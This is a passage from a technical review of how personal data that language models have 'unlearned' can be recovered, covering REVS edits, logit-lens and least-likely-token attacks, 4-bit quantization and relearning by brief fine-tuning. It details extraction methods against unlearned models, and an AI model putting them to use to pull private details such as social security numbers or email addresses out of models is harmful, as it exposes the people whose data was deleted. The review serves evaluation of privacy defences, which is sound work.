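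For social security numbers, the lens recovers almost nothing beyond what the output reveals. MEMIT keeps more of the other numbers than REVS does, 84% against 70%. REVS generalizes better. When the researchers deleted a number using one sentence and then tested other sentences containing it, REVS scored 80 and MEMIT 61.

The project page suggests that the email addresses were harder to unlearn because data memorized in pretraining may be more deeply ingrained. This could well be true, since a frequent address appears in many contexts over a long training run, while brief fine-tuning on 200 sentences may leave a shallower trace. But the gap could also arise because a model can often work out parts of an email address from the names around it, which it can't do for a random nine-digit social security number.

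A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Llama-3 splits numbers into groups of up to three digits. If a model was never trained on a particular social security number, but predicts that a three-digit group comes next and ranks the 1,000 possible groups at random, the right group has a 10% chance of being in the top 100. Two demoted groups have a 1% chance of both being there. The average score at one layer would then be about 99.7, and a little lower after taking the minimum over several layers. A model that was never trained on the number, or a successfully edited one, should therefore score close to 100.

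For an email address, a model without the data could score much lower, because a surname in the prompt will push that surname's tokens up the ranking. A score of 81 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model remembers the address. Without a comparison model, there's no way to tell how much of the remaining 19 points comes from memory and how much from inference.

### Llama-3 and the attack that separates nothing

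The 2025 version, published in the Findings of ACL, moves the main experiments to Llama-3-8B and adds the URLs. It also adds more rival methods, including Max-Entropy, which flattens the logit lens's probabilities; RMU, which disrupts hidden states; and NPO (negative preference optimization), which trains the model to treat the deleted text as a dispreferred answer. The study combines the three attack scores into a harmonic mean, an average that a single low score pulls down sharply.

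REVS reached a combined resistance of 99 on social security numbers, while Max-Entropy reached only 14, even though Max-Entropy had protected GPT-J best when Patil and colleagues deleted one-token facts with ROME. A social security number is a sequence of digits, and a flat distribution at one position doesn't automatically carry over to the next.

On email addresses the order reversed, with Max-Entropy scoring 72.8 and REVS 72.0. The gap is too small to mean much, since the combined scores for email addresses on GPT-J varied by more than a point between runs. It is fair to call the two methods equal on this dataset, and neither came close to the result for social security numbers.

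The delta attack also inflates these combined scores for every method. The unedited Llama-3 model already scored between 91 and 97 on it. Since the attack fails even when the model still contains the data, a high score after an edit is not evidence that the edit removed anything. In the GPT-J results for email addresses, REVS raised the delta score only from 83.8, with no edit, to 87.1. The delta score still has the same weight in the average as the other scores. For fine-tuning on GPT-J's email addresses, the harmonic mean of all three attack scores is about 50, and it would be about 42 without the delta attack.

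The attack's severe failure is surprising, because the original Probability Delta attack found nearly all the answers in a practically unedited GPT-J. The most likely reason is that the newer version compares raw scores, while the older one compared probabilities. If a junk token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, its raw score rises by about 6.9 ($\ln 1000$) relative to a token whose probability stays the same. A correct token that goes from 10% to 60% gains only about 1.8 ($\ln 6$). In a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, many junk tokens will move further than the correct one. Comparing probabilities avoids this problem, because the correct token gains 50 percentage points and the junk token only about one in a million. The newer attack also has to catch two tokens between the same pair of layers, which makes it harder.

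On Llama-3, the logit-lens attack scores almost the same as an attack on the output alone, so reading the intermediate layers added almost nothing. The edits may have hidden the data about equally well in every layer. Or the score may miss traces in the middle layers, either because the plain logit lens reads those layers badly or because the two tokens rarely rank high at the same layer. An attacker could check for missed traces by using the tuned lens and by combining tokens from different layers. Until someone does, the Llama-3 results offer much less assurance about intermediate layers than the attack's name implies.

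The perturbation attack is therefore the only one of the three that adds much on Llama-3, and its baseline also isn't zero. Unedited GPT-J scored 44 on email addresses, because random characters in the prompt often stop the model from recalling the address.

On URLs, both RMU and NPO left Llama-3 more vulnerable to perturbed prompts than it was before any edit. Neither method is designed to control a token's rank in the intermediate layers, which might explain why they gave little protection, but not why they increased the vulnerability. A developer who tested only the original prompts and compared the result with a perfect score of 100 would see only that the deletion was incomplete. To see the increase, the developer would have to compare the edited and unedited models' scores under the perturbed-prompt attack.

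### What else the edit deletes

REVS is less selective than its high scores suggest. On Llama-3, specificity was 66 for email addresses and 31 for URLs, so the edited model lost about a third of the addresses and more than two-thirds of the URLs it was supposed to keep.

The loss probably follows from the design, because the edit changes a neuron's column, which is the same for every prompt. If the neuron promoted "mere" in one person's address, it will no longer do so in anyone else's. The damage is smaller for rare tokens, since few other sequences contain them, but email addresses and URLs from the same organization share their rarest parts. Numbers are even more likely to share tokens, because there are only 1,000 possible groups of three digits. Bau Lab notes in *Unlearning Personally Identifiable Information from OLMo*, a small replication on another open language model, that social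 security numbers have number tokens in common, so deleting one affects others.

Whether the loss of other data is harmful depends on its type. Users rarely need a language model to recite a stranger's email address, so a developer might welcome the loss of other addresses too. Users are more likely to want a URL. In either case, the loss shows that REVS doesn't delete one person's data in isolation.

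Llama-3 also did worse on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, after editing. Some loss would be unsurprising, at least for the social security numbers, because the edit demotes number tokens that the model also uses for arithmetic. Tests of ordinary text prediction may not reveal such damage. On GPT-J, deleting the email addresses with REVS raised perplexity only from 8.129 to 8.148, even though the model lost 31% of the addresses it was meant to retain.

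Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that REVS scales to much larger amounts of data or works for other kinds of naturally memorized information. They also call for finer attacks that read the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers separately. Their three attacks read the hidden state, which is a running sum, so they would miss a token that one component adds and another cancels within the same layer. None of the three attacks retrains the model, so the study doesn't test relearning.

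### When someone can guess the hidden tokens

The argument for editing only two tokens is that the rest of the address is useless without them. This holds for a social security number, because if the two hidden tokens are three-digit groups, an attacker who knows all the other digits still has a million combinations to try.

If the two rarest tokens in Ilse Varenkamp's email address both come from her surname, an attacker who knows her name can type "ilse.varenkamp@" after the prompt and let the model continue. The model may well complete the address, because REVS did not target the tokens of the domain. If the rarest tokens come from the domain instead, an attacker who knows where she works can fill them in. The resistance score could be 100 in both cases, because it measures whether the model reveals the demoted tokens, and the attacker already knows them.

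Data from the Enron emails suggest that many memorized addresses are like hers. Huang and colleagues identified 28 common ways of forming the part before the @ sign from a person's name, such as first name, dot, last name, or initial plus last name. Of the 285 addresses that the largest GPT-Neo model completed when given 200 tokens of training text, 243 followed one of these patterns. Ten of the patterns apply to a name with two parts and 17 to a name with three, so an attacker who knew the name and the domain could find about 85% of those memorized addresses within 20 guesses each, without using a model.

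The attacker needs to know the domain. Even then, a single guess succeeded only 16% of the time when Huang and colleagues used a fixed rule for each length of name. The success rate rose to 43% when they had another person's address at the same domain and could copy its pattern. Companies often publish such addresses.

The same uncertainty affects the choice of what to delete. Luo and colleagues repeated the usual memorization test on GPT-J with the Enron emails and got 333 correct completions. On average, 77% of each recovered address overlapped with the prompt, compared with 55% of each address the model failed to complete. Most of the overlap came from the names of people and organizations. They also ran a separate test on multilingual models, which completed addresses that were not in the training data about as often as addresses from the training data with the same degree of overlap.

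The gap between 77% and 55% on GPT-J is narrower than the gap in the largest multilingual model, so inference may explain less of what GPT-J recovers. But if a large share of the addresses in the REVS datasets can be inferred, demoting their tokens mostly makes the model worse at an inference any outsider can make and gives their owners little extra privacy.

The two-token edit should help most with an address such as moonpie_4417@northmere.org. An attacker can't infer "moonpie" or the digits from the person's name or employer, so hiding those parts hides the address. REVS might not choose them, because it selects tokens by how rare they are in general, and "mere" might be rarer than "pie". A developer could instead pick the tokens that are hardest to predict from the person's name and employer, for example by using the predictions of a model that wasn't trained on the data. Ilse Varenkamp's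 address may have no token that is hard to predict, and no edit to the model would keep her address from someone who can guess it.

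## Probing output scores and compressing the model

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, made models unlearn invented personal details, including random numbers that nobody could guess. Reading the scores that the models afterwards gave to each possible digit recovered most of the numbers under four of the five unlearning methods. Storing the weights at lower precision, which had brought back deleted text in an earlier study, recovered almost nothing.

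### Unlearning the details of invented people

The researchers invented 400 people and gave each one a year of birth between 1975 and 2005, a blood type, a six-character Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They worded each question four ways, which produced 6,400 question-answer pairs. They trained DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B on these pairs until the models reproduced every answer exactly.

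They then deleted one kind of detail at a time, for 20 people when deleting birth years or blood types but only five when deleting postcodes or insurance numbers. All five deletion methods fine-tuned the model rather than editing it. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the true answer less likely. GradDiff adds training on data the model should keep, while GA+KL instead adds a penalty for changes in the model's predictions on that data. NPO, one of the alternatives to REVS, also makes the true answer less likely, but pushes less strongly as its probability falls. Preference optimization (PO) trains the model to reply with refusals such as "I don't know".

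Hu and colleagues measured success by the error in the recovered value, which ranges from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. For a postcode, the error is the share of wrong characters. For an insurance number, it is the number of single-digit corrections needed, divided by nine. A high error means the detail appears to be gone.

### Choosing the least likely character

The attacker starts by giving the model a question together with the beginning of its answer, such as "Taylor Zimmerman's address postcode is". The model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The attacker ignores all of them except the characters that could come next, which are letters in the first, third and fifth positions of a postcode and digits in the others. From these the attacker takes the least likely one, adds it to the prompt and repeats the process:

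$$v_t = \arg\min_{v \in V_t} \, p(v \mid q, v_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $v_{<t}$ the characters chosen so far and $V_t$ the set of characters allowed at position $t$. For blood types, the attacker computes the probability of each of the eight possible answers and picks the least probable one.

This works because gradient ascent specifically lowers the probability of the true characters. Suppose the next digit of someone's number is 5. In a model that never saw the number, 5 should be about as likely as any other digit. After gradient ascent, the probability of 5 might be one in a million, while the other nine digits share the rest. The model will almost never write 5, but anyone who can see all ten scores can identify it by its unusually low score.

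Attacking PO requires the opposite approach because PO makes a refusal more likely without directly lowering the probability of the true value, whose characters can remain the most likely of those allowed. The attacker supplies the start of the answer to get past the refusal, then takes the highest-scoring allowed character each time. The table shows what DeepSeek-7B produced for one invented person, whose postcode is N5J2E7.

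| Method | Ordinary reply | Most likely characters | Least likely characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 888888888… | X8X8X8 | G5J2E7 |
| GradDiff | 0000000000… | A8A6P1 | N5J2E7 |
| GA+KL | 7766667888… | J7B1B1 | N5J2E7 |
| PO | "I'm not familiar with that topic." | N5J2E3 | R3R9P3 |
| NPO | J2M1N4 | J2M1N4 | N3N3P2 |

Hu and colleagues describe their setting as a white-box audit, in which the auditor knows everything about the model and the unlearning method. But the attack uses only the scores at the final layer, whereas the logit lens uses the layers before it. Gray-box access would therefore be enough if the interface returned a score for every allowed character. An interface that listed only the few most likely tokens would leave out the lowest-scoring ones. An attacker who didn't know the unlearning method could try both directions and get two candidates.

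### How much the scores gave away

After GA+KL, the ordinary replies had an error of 100% on postcodes. Choosing the least likely characters lowered the error to about 3%. Hu and colleagues describe this as recovering nearly 97% of the postcodes, but there were only five postcodes and 20 questions, and no whole number of either comes to 97%. The figure must be the share of correct characters, and 116 out of 120 would fit.

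For PO on DeepSeek-7B, choosing the most likely characters reduced the error from 82% to 3% for birth years and from 53% to 33% for insurance numbers. PO had deleted the insurance numbers poorly even before this, since random digits would have an error much higher than 53%.

NPO resisted extraction best. Taking the most likely characters barely helped, so the researchers kept the $N$ most likely sequences instead of just one. When $N$ was at least 10, the best of these was closer to the true postcode than the best of $N$ random guesses. Some information had therefore survived NPO, though far less than under the other methods.

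Hu and colleagues ran the comparison missing from the GPT-J experiments by training another DeepSeek-7B on all the data except the details to be deleted. Choosing the least likely characters left this model's error unchanged for postcodes and insurance numbers, and changed it only slightly for the other two details. Guessing therefore can't explain the recoveries, and gradient ascent and its two variants had suppressed the data without removing it. The main reservations are that the study covered only five people for the two details that are hard to guess, and that its models had been trained repeatedly on every answer in a short fine-tuning run.

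Training for longer with GradDiff made the numbers easier to recover. The error in the ordinary replies rose as training went on, but the error of the attack fell. Higher learning rates, which change the weights more at each step, defeated the attack in some runs but also damaged the model. In one GA+KL run, the model's accuracy on the other data fell almost to zero. Hu and colleagues propose no defense.

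Chatbot users can't see the scores, but they can sample many replies, as in the rewording attack. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found that answers missing from an unlearned model's most probable reply often appeared when they sampled repeatedly. In one example, three unlearned models each gave the new number of a Polish bus route, 669, at least once in 64 samples. So did a model that had never trained on the source article, perhaps because the question mentioned the old number, 666.

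Their defense samples replies during unlearning and adds the worst leaks to the forget set. On TOFU, it kept leakage close to zero even with 128 samples. But sampling almost never produces the lowest-ranked tokens, so this test could miss the leak that Hu and colleagues exploited. Pushing leaked answers further down the ranking might even make them easier to find at the bottom.

### How rounding can undo a deletion

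Developers often compress a model before using it by storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. This is called quantization, and it rounds every weight to one of a small number of levels. For a block of weights $w$ stored in $N$ bits, the simplest version is

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between levels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, illustrate this with a block whose largest weight is 200. With 4 bits, the levels are 25 apart. If unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 34, both values round to 25, and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the levels are only about 1.6 apart, so 30 becomes 29.7 and 34 becomes 34.4, and most of the change survives.

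A small change can still move a weight to a different level if the weight lies near the boundary between two levels. But if the changes are typically a hundredth of the gap between levels, only about one weight in a hundred will move. The compressed unlearned model then has nearly the same weights as the compressed original.

Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested this on MUSE, a set of unlearning tests that uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Models unlearned with methods that also tried to preserve their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. GPTQ and AWQ, more elaborate 4-bit methods that use sample text to reduce the rounding error, brought back about as much of the knowledge as simple rounding.

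For one version of NPO, the overlap between the model's continuations and the deleted news articles rose from 0.3 to 33.2 after 4-bit rounding. The original model scored 34.2 after the same rounding, so by this measure rounding had undone almost all of the unlearning. A model that had never been trained on the articles scored 18.5, so over half of the recovered overlap could have come from ordinary prediction.

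The usual unlearning methods are vulnerable to rounding because they change the weights as little as possible to preserve the model's other knowledge. Zhang and colleagues' defense, SURE, makes larger changes, but only in the parts of the model most involved in producing the deleted text. On the Harry Potter books, it cut the overlap after rounding from 66.0 to 0 for the same version of NPO, but the compressed model's score on related material it was meant to keep fell from 53.2 to 43.2. *QUAIL* (2026) proposes a training objective designed to make the forgetting survive rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a method that left an overlap of 5.8 with the news articles after 4-bit rounding, compared with 20.1 for a model trained without them.

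### Why the private numbers didn't come back

Hu and colleagues applied rounding to their own unlearned models, with and without the attack on the scores. The table gives the error for insurance numbers.

| Precision and attack | Gradient ascent | GradDiff | GA+KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, ordinary reply | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 8-bit, ordinary reply | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
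| 4-bit, ordinary reply | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 16-bit, least likely digits | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 8-bit, least likely digits | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| 4-bit, least likely digits | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Rounding alone recovered very little. Rounding to 4 bits also made the attack on the scores much less accurate, raising its error from 0.11 to 0.80 for GA+KL. Rounding does not seem to have returned the models to their original state. That should have made the true digits the most likely ones again, but choosing the most likely digits gave errors of 0.82 to 0.93.

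Hu and colleagues explain the result by saying that private information has a different structure from general knowledge. Facts about a subject support one another, but nobody can infer one person's insurance number from another's. This difference in the data is real, but it doesn't explain the result very well, because whether a weight crosses a rounding boundary depends on the size of the change, not on what the weight helps to store.

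A model may not store private details separately from one another. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) made models unlearn some of the personal data in the Enron emails and looked at what happened to the rest. The models were more likely to forget another detail if training on it would push the weights in a similar direction to training on an unlearned one (a correlation of 0.73). Links between senders and recipients didn't predict which other details the models would forget (−0.04).

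The size of the weight changes is a more direct explanation. Hu and colleagues used learning rates 20 to 100 times higher than the 0.00001 typical of MUSE. They also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank matrix to add to each weight matrix. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, recommend this combination because it can produce changes large enough to survive rounding. In one of their tests on the Harry Potter books, the overlap with the deleted text was 16.8 before 4-bit rounding and 17.0 after.

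However, their models unlearned without LoRA didn't regain the text either. In the matching test, the overlap fell from 51.4 to 38.7, so the study doesn't show that LoRA prevented recovery. LoRA also doesn't guarantee protection. For a model unlearned with GradDiff and LoRA in *DurableUn* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the score on deleted TOFU facts 18.9-fold, from 0.008 to about 0.15.

Rounding may also have erased the insurance numbers from the models. It can only bring back what the original model can still produce after being rounded, and Hu and colleagues don't report how well their rounded original models reproduced the numbers. Small errors matter more here than in a passage from a novel, because a nine-digit number is useless if a few digits are wrong.

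Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal*, provide some support for this. They trained small models on invented business emails containing random reference numbers, then compressed them without any unlearning. Their main 1-billion-parameter model reproduced none of the planted records after compression with AWQ or GPTQ, but 5.3% after compression with a 4-bit method that uses no sample text. They link the difference to rounding errors in parts of the model that help predict rare tokens.

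Large weight changes and the loss of exact digits both seem more likely to explain the result than private facts being unrelated. Testing the compressed original model would show whether compression left anything to recover, and repeating the unlearning at a MUSE learning rate would show how much the size of the weight changes mattered. Without these tests, the result is weak evidence that compression is harmless for private data in general.

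### What carries over to edited models

The attack on the scores should work on some edits, depending on where they leave the true answer in the ranking. Fact Erasure, like gradient ascent, could leave it conspicuously low. After Empty Response or PME, as after PO, the true answer may still be near the top once the attacker rules out the harmless reply. An attacker who also had the original model could compare the two models' scores instead of looking for an extreme value in one set.

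REVS seems better prepared, since Ashuach and colleagues avoid moving tokens to the bottom of the ranking. But an attacker looking for a social security number compares only the number tokens. The edit may still rank the true three-digit group last among these, even with thousands of unrelated words below it. The attacks on REVS collected the lowest-ranked tokens in the whole vocabulary, so they could have missed this. It would be safer to give the token the rank it would have among the plausible alternatives in a model that never saw the number.

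The evidence on compressing edited models is more direct, but it comes from edits that insert facts. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, used MEMIT to write new answers into Llama-3-8B in batches of 50, and compressed the model to 4 bits either before or after editing. In the better order, the score for giving the new answer was 0.93 out of 1 with AWQ compression and 0.84 with GPTQ. The other order lowered the AWQ score by 0.01 and the GPTQ score by 0.03. Most of the inserted answers therefore survived compression.

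Those scores don't show whether the old answers became easier to extract from the compressed models. Deletion edits may also differ from insertions in how much they change each weight. *TULIP*, whose unlearning update changes the model along a single direction, withstood 8-bit rounding but became less robust at 4 bits, probably because the update was too localized. ROME's rank-one edits are similarly narrow, so a developer who uses them to delete data should rerun the extraction attacks on the compressed model. Later tests of methods that overwrite a true value with a false one include this step.

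## Bringing deleted data back by brief fine-tuning

Anyone who has an edited model's weights can train it further, and some companies let customers fine-tune models they host. A relearning attack uses this further training to bring back deleted data. Suppose a developer has edited 100 people's phone numbers out of a model, and an attacker already knows 50 of them. The attacker fine-tunes the edited model on those 50 numbers, then asks it for the rest. If the model gives the other 50 correctly, and nobody could have worked them out from the attacker's 50, those numbers must still have been in the weights after the edit.

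The attack can work because unlearning often teaches a model a general behavior, such as refusing questions about phone numbers. Training the model to answer those questions about 50 people also makes it less likely to refuse when asked about anyone else.

If the attacker fine-tuned the model on all 100 numbers and it then recited them, the result would not be evidence about the edit, since the model could have learned the numbers from the fine-tuning. A weaker form of the same problem arises when the 100 people work for one company, because the 50 known items can teach the model the shared first digits or the usual form of an address. A sound experiment therefore tests items that neither appear in the training items nor can be inferred from them. It also applies the same fine-tuning to a comparison model whose earlier training included none of the data. Anything the comparison model recovers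 comes from the fine-tuning or from guessing, so only the edited model's lead over it is evidence that the data survived.

### Facts that nobody could infer from one another

The design with held-out items comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They start from a strict definition of removal. If a method has fully removed the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, 1948, then the weights should look just as they would if the true year had been 1949, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

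$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the weights reveal about the answer. No attack can extract from the weights what they carry no information about, so a method that meets this condition achieves removal. The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess.

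To estimate whether information remains, the researchers divided each of four sets of facts into five groups of 157. They made Llama-3-8B unlearn all five groups, fine-tuned it on four and tested it on the fifth. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the fine-tuning and the test used multiple-choice questions. The facts were the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, questions about hazardous knowledge, and the birth years of invented people. Their measure, the recovery rate, is

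$$\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}$$

with both accuracies taken on the held-out group. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other questions.

The recovery rate is not corrected for guessing. On a four-option test, a model that had truly lost the facts would still get about 25% right, which is a recovery rate of 36% if the original model scores 70%. The 88% recovery rate is far above that. The researchers also chose the attacker's learning rate using accuracy on the held-out facts, which slightly overstates the attack's success. A real attacker could do almost the same by holding back some of the known facts for validation.

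The invented birth years most closely resemble personal data, and the model had to be fine-tuned to learn them before unlearning. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning appears more robust in experiments of this kind than it is for facts learned in pretraining. Many studies of private data, including most of those below, also use details learned by fine-tuning.

Earlier tests often trained the model on the deleted data itself and counted the steps until it could reproduce that data. Deeb and Roger object that this measure has no reliable baseline, so researchers can't tell whether a given number of steps means the information was hidden or gone. A deletion method can also score well simply by making the model slow to fine-tune.

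### Attackers with part of the data, or none

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, make the same distinction between relearning and learning. They point out that in an earlier test, researchers fine-tuned a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked it questions that those books answer.

Researchers tested this on TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors. They used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, unlearn ten of the authors. They then fine-tuned it on questions about some of the authors' books and asked it about books those questions never mentioned. One author had written "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". When asked to name more of this author's books, the unlearned model made up the title "Tensor Law". After fine-tuning on questions that mentioned only "Promise by the Seine", it answered "Le Petit Sultan". In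 a similar experiment, Llama-2-7B recovered the name Hermione Granger after fine-tuning on Harry Potter passages that left her out.

The attack found more than 70% of the held-out names when the unlearning had been light. It worked less well as the unlearning went further and, on TOFU, when the attacker trained for more than 40 steps.

Some attacks need none of the deleted data. Hu, Fu and colleagues brought back memorized sentences from a Harry Potter novel by fine-tuning on general information about the characters that GPT-4 had written. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) considers an attacker who has no real private details and fine-tunes the model on its own answers. The study targets details that later training had made hard to recover, so it concerns ordinary forgetting rather than deletion.

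*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that sentence structure matters more than topic when choosing fine-tuning data to recover deleted information. This could make personal data especially vulnerable, because a list of deletion requests easily turns into hundreds of questions with the same wording. An attacker might then recover deleted phone numbers by fine-tuning on the numbers of people who never asked for deletion. In the study, varying the sentence structure in the forget set consistently reduced this kind of recovery and made unlearning faster.

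### Nineteen methods and the Enron emails

The largest test on personal data is *PrivUn*, in which Chen and colleagues attacked 19 unlearning methods. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on personal details from the Enron emails together with BBC news articles, and trained a comparison model on the news alone. Every question took the form "Tell me the [type of detail] of [person]". They then used each method to unlearn either a fifth or half of the personal details, to imitate a developer who can't find all the private data in a training set.

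The attacker asked for each detail in three ways: directly, after a few example questions with answers, and after fine-tuning the model on 50 items. Nine of the 19 methods are basic, and the other ten are variants that also try to preserve the model's behavior on the news. Of those not described earlier, DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal to the true answer. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model further on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. WHP trains the model on replacement answers derived from a similar copy.

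The table shows the percentage of details recovered when each basic method unlearned a fifth of them. The last column is a score for answering questions about the news, where higher is better.

| Model or method | Changes only selected weights? | Direct question | With examples | After fine-tuning | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 14.5 | 29.9 | 60.6 | 27.4 |
| Trained on news only | – | 0.0 | 5.0 | 13.1 | 26.7 |
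| Gradient ascent | No | 0.5 | 0.5 | 54.3 | 26.7 |
| NPO | No | 0.5 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 23.8 |
| DPO | No | 0.0 | 30.6 | 66.0 | 10.0 |
| Task vector | No | 2.9 | 12.7 | 66.1 | 26.5 |
| RMU | Yes, layers 20–27 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.3 | 8.4 |
| WHP | No | 1.6 | 22.7 | 66.7 | 28.8 |
| "I don't know" answers | No | 16.7 | 32.6 | 67.7 | 29.0 |
| Random answers | No | 12.3 | 37.3 | 65.9 | 29.3 |
| Shuffled answers | No | 30.7 | 38.1 | 25.9 | 29.1 |

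Unlike DEPN, none of these methods first locates the neurons that hold the data. RMU comes closest to a localized edit, since it changes only the top eight of the model's 28 layers.

Fine-tuning on 50 items raised recovery from 14.5% to 60.6% even in the original model, from which nothing had been deleted, evidently because it trained the model to answer this kind of question. Recovery from the comparison model rose from almost zero to 13.1%. A method that hid nothing should therefore end up near 61%, and one that removed the data near 13%. NPO had looked nearly perfect when the attacker only asked questions, but after fine-tuning, recovery reached 56.8%, which is 92% of the way from 13.1% to 60.6%.

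The paper doesn't specify where the 50 items came from, so some of them may have been among the details tested, but this could explain only a small part of the recovery. The percentages are consistent with a forget set of about 4,100 details, of which 820 were unlearned. If all 50 items had come from those 820, learning them directly would have added only about 6 percentage points.

A more serious problem is that some models were fine-tuned for longer than others. The comparison model and NPO trained on the 50 items for three passes, while gradient ascent, DPO and RMU had ten. The results for those three methods might look less bad beside a comparison model that had also trained for ten passes. An error in the other direction is also possible, because the Llama model may have been pretrained on the Enron emails. Ashuach and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B had memorized addresses from the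 Pile, which includes those emails. Some of the 13.1% could therefore come from memory rather than guessing.

Chen and colleagues interpret a large difference between recovery after fine-tuning and recovery by direct questions as a sign of shallow forgetting. The difference exceeds 50 percentage points for 15 of the 19 methods. But it is also 46 points for the original model, which had no data removed, so it mostly reflects practice with the question format. Comparing recovery after fine-tuning with that of the two reference models gives firmer evidence.

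The methods differed more when the prompt included examples than when it contained only direct questions. The DPO model revealed nothing in response to direct questions, but with examples it revealed 30.6%, about as much as the original model. A few questions with real answers apparently set a pattern that overrides the model's training to refuse. This attack requires a few genuine details to use as examples, but no access to the weights. With examples, the gradient ascent and NPO models revealed less than the comparison model's 5%. For these two methods, an auditor who ran only this test would have found no sign that the data was still in the model.

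RMU is the only basic method that stayed near the comparison model, apart from an odd result for shuffled answers, but it also lost more than two-thirds of its score on the news questions. A model that does this badly on them may have trouble answering any question, so the 18.3% doesn't show clean removal.

The shuffled answers made the model reveal more than before when asked directly, and then less after fine-tuning. When the same method unlearned half the details instead of a fifth, fine-tuning recovered 62.5%, so the 25.9% looks like a chance result of one setting. The researchers describe the fine-tuning measure as unstable and sensitive to the items used. With a fifth of the details to unlearn, the variants of gradient ascent and NPO that penalized changes in the model's predictions barely deleted anything, since they still gave 12.2% in reply to direct questions.

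### When the comparison model does just as well

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2-Large and regard the results as confirmation. After ten passes over 50 items, the original model gave 46.7% of the details, and the comparison model, which had never trained on them, gave 42.1%. With examples in the prompt, the two gave 39.0% and 35.2%.

After fine-tuning, a GPT-2 unlearned with NPO combined with training on the news gave 40% of the details, but the comparison model shows that it might have lost them all beforehand. Fine-tuning could still produce that figure, probably because many Enron addresses follow from a person's name and 50 examples are enough to teach the pattern. The GPT-2 results are therefore weak evidence about any of the methods.

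The researchers also used 424 questions from TOFU about authors' birthplaces and dates of birth, which are harder to guess. The comparison model recovered only 2.1% after fine-tuning, compared with 41.8% for the original. After gradient ascent on a fifth of the items, the attack recovered 26.2% of those items and 8.8% of the rest. After NPO, it recovered 38.1% and 17.4%, respectively. The lower figures are safer evidence because the unlearned items may have overlapped with those used for fine-tuning, and any overlap would matter more in such a small set. These figures are still well above 2.1%, so both methods had suppressed the data.

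### Side effects that follow gradients

In the Enron experiment, unlearning a fifth of the details also hid the other four-fifths. After gradient ascent combined with training on news, direct questions recovered 0.2% of the unlearned details and 0.4% of the others. Fine-tuning then raised these rates to 53.1% and 53.3%.

The *PrivUn* study linked these side effects to gradients, not to who had emailed whom. A detail's gradient is the direction in which changing the weights makes the model worse at that detail. The study compared gradients by their dot product.

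Some calculus shows why. Gradient ascent on the deleted details moves the weights by $\eta\,\bar{g}$, where $\bar{g}$ is their average gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. For another detail $i$ with gradient $g_i$, a small step of this kind changes the loss by about

$$\Delta L_i \approx \eta\; g_i \cdot \bar{g}$$

The loss is minus the log-probability of the detail, so $\Delta L_i$ is the drop in its log-probability, which is also how Chen and colleagues measure forgetting. Their correlation of 0.73 for gradient ascent is therefore close to what the approximation predicts for small updates on any kind of data. They conclude that private details, unlike general knowledge, are linked through gradients. But they didn't measure the same correlation for general knowledge, where the approximation should also hold.

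The formula also explains the attack. Fine-tuning on a known detail $j$ moves the weights by $-\eta\,g_j$ and lowers the loss on detail $i$ by about $\eta\,g_i \cdot g_j$. When the two gradients point in similar directions, training on one answer makes the other more likely. Questions with identical wording will have partly similar gradients for that reason alone, even in a model that never saw the answers. This similarity produces the recovery in the comparison model.

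The result means that nobody can tell from an organization chart whose data a deletion will affect. The address of one of the best-connected people in the email network became about 42 times more probable after the model unlearned other people's details. Wu, Dong and colleagues found this same effect, the privacy seesaw, after editing neurons. A developer could compute the gradients before a deletion to see whose data is at risk.

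The researchers used gradient ascent to unlearn only the 10% of details whose gradients best matched the average. Fine-tuning then recovered 32.2%, about the same as after unlearning a random half. Unlearning fewer details saves work, but the recovery rate is still more than twice the comparison model's 13.1%.

### Data left in many layers

The study's other explanation for the easy recovery is that most methods change only the end of the computation. To check this, the researchers compared the hidden states of the original and unlearned models layer by layer using centered kernel alignment, which equals 1 when the two models arrange a set of inputs in the same way. For NPO, the score stayed above 0.98 until layer 24 of 28 and then dropped sharply. For RMU, it fell to 0.83 at layer 20.

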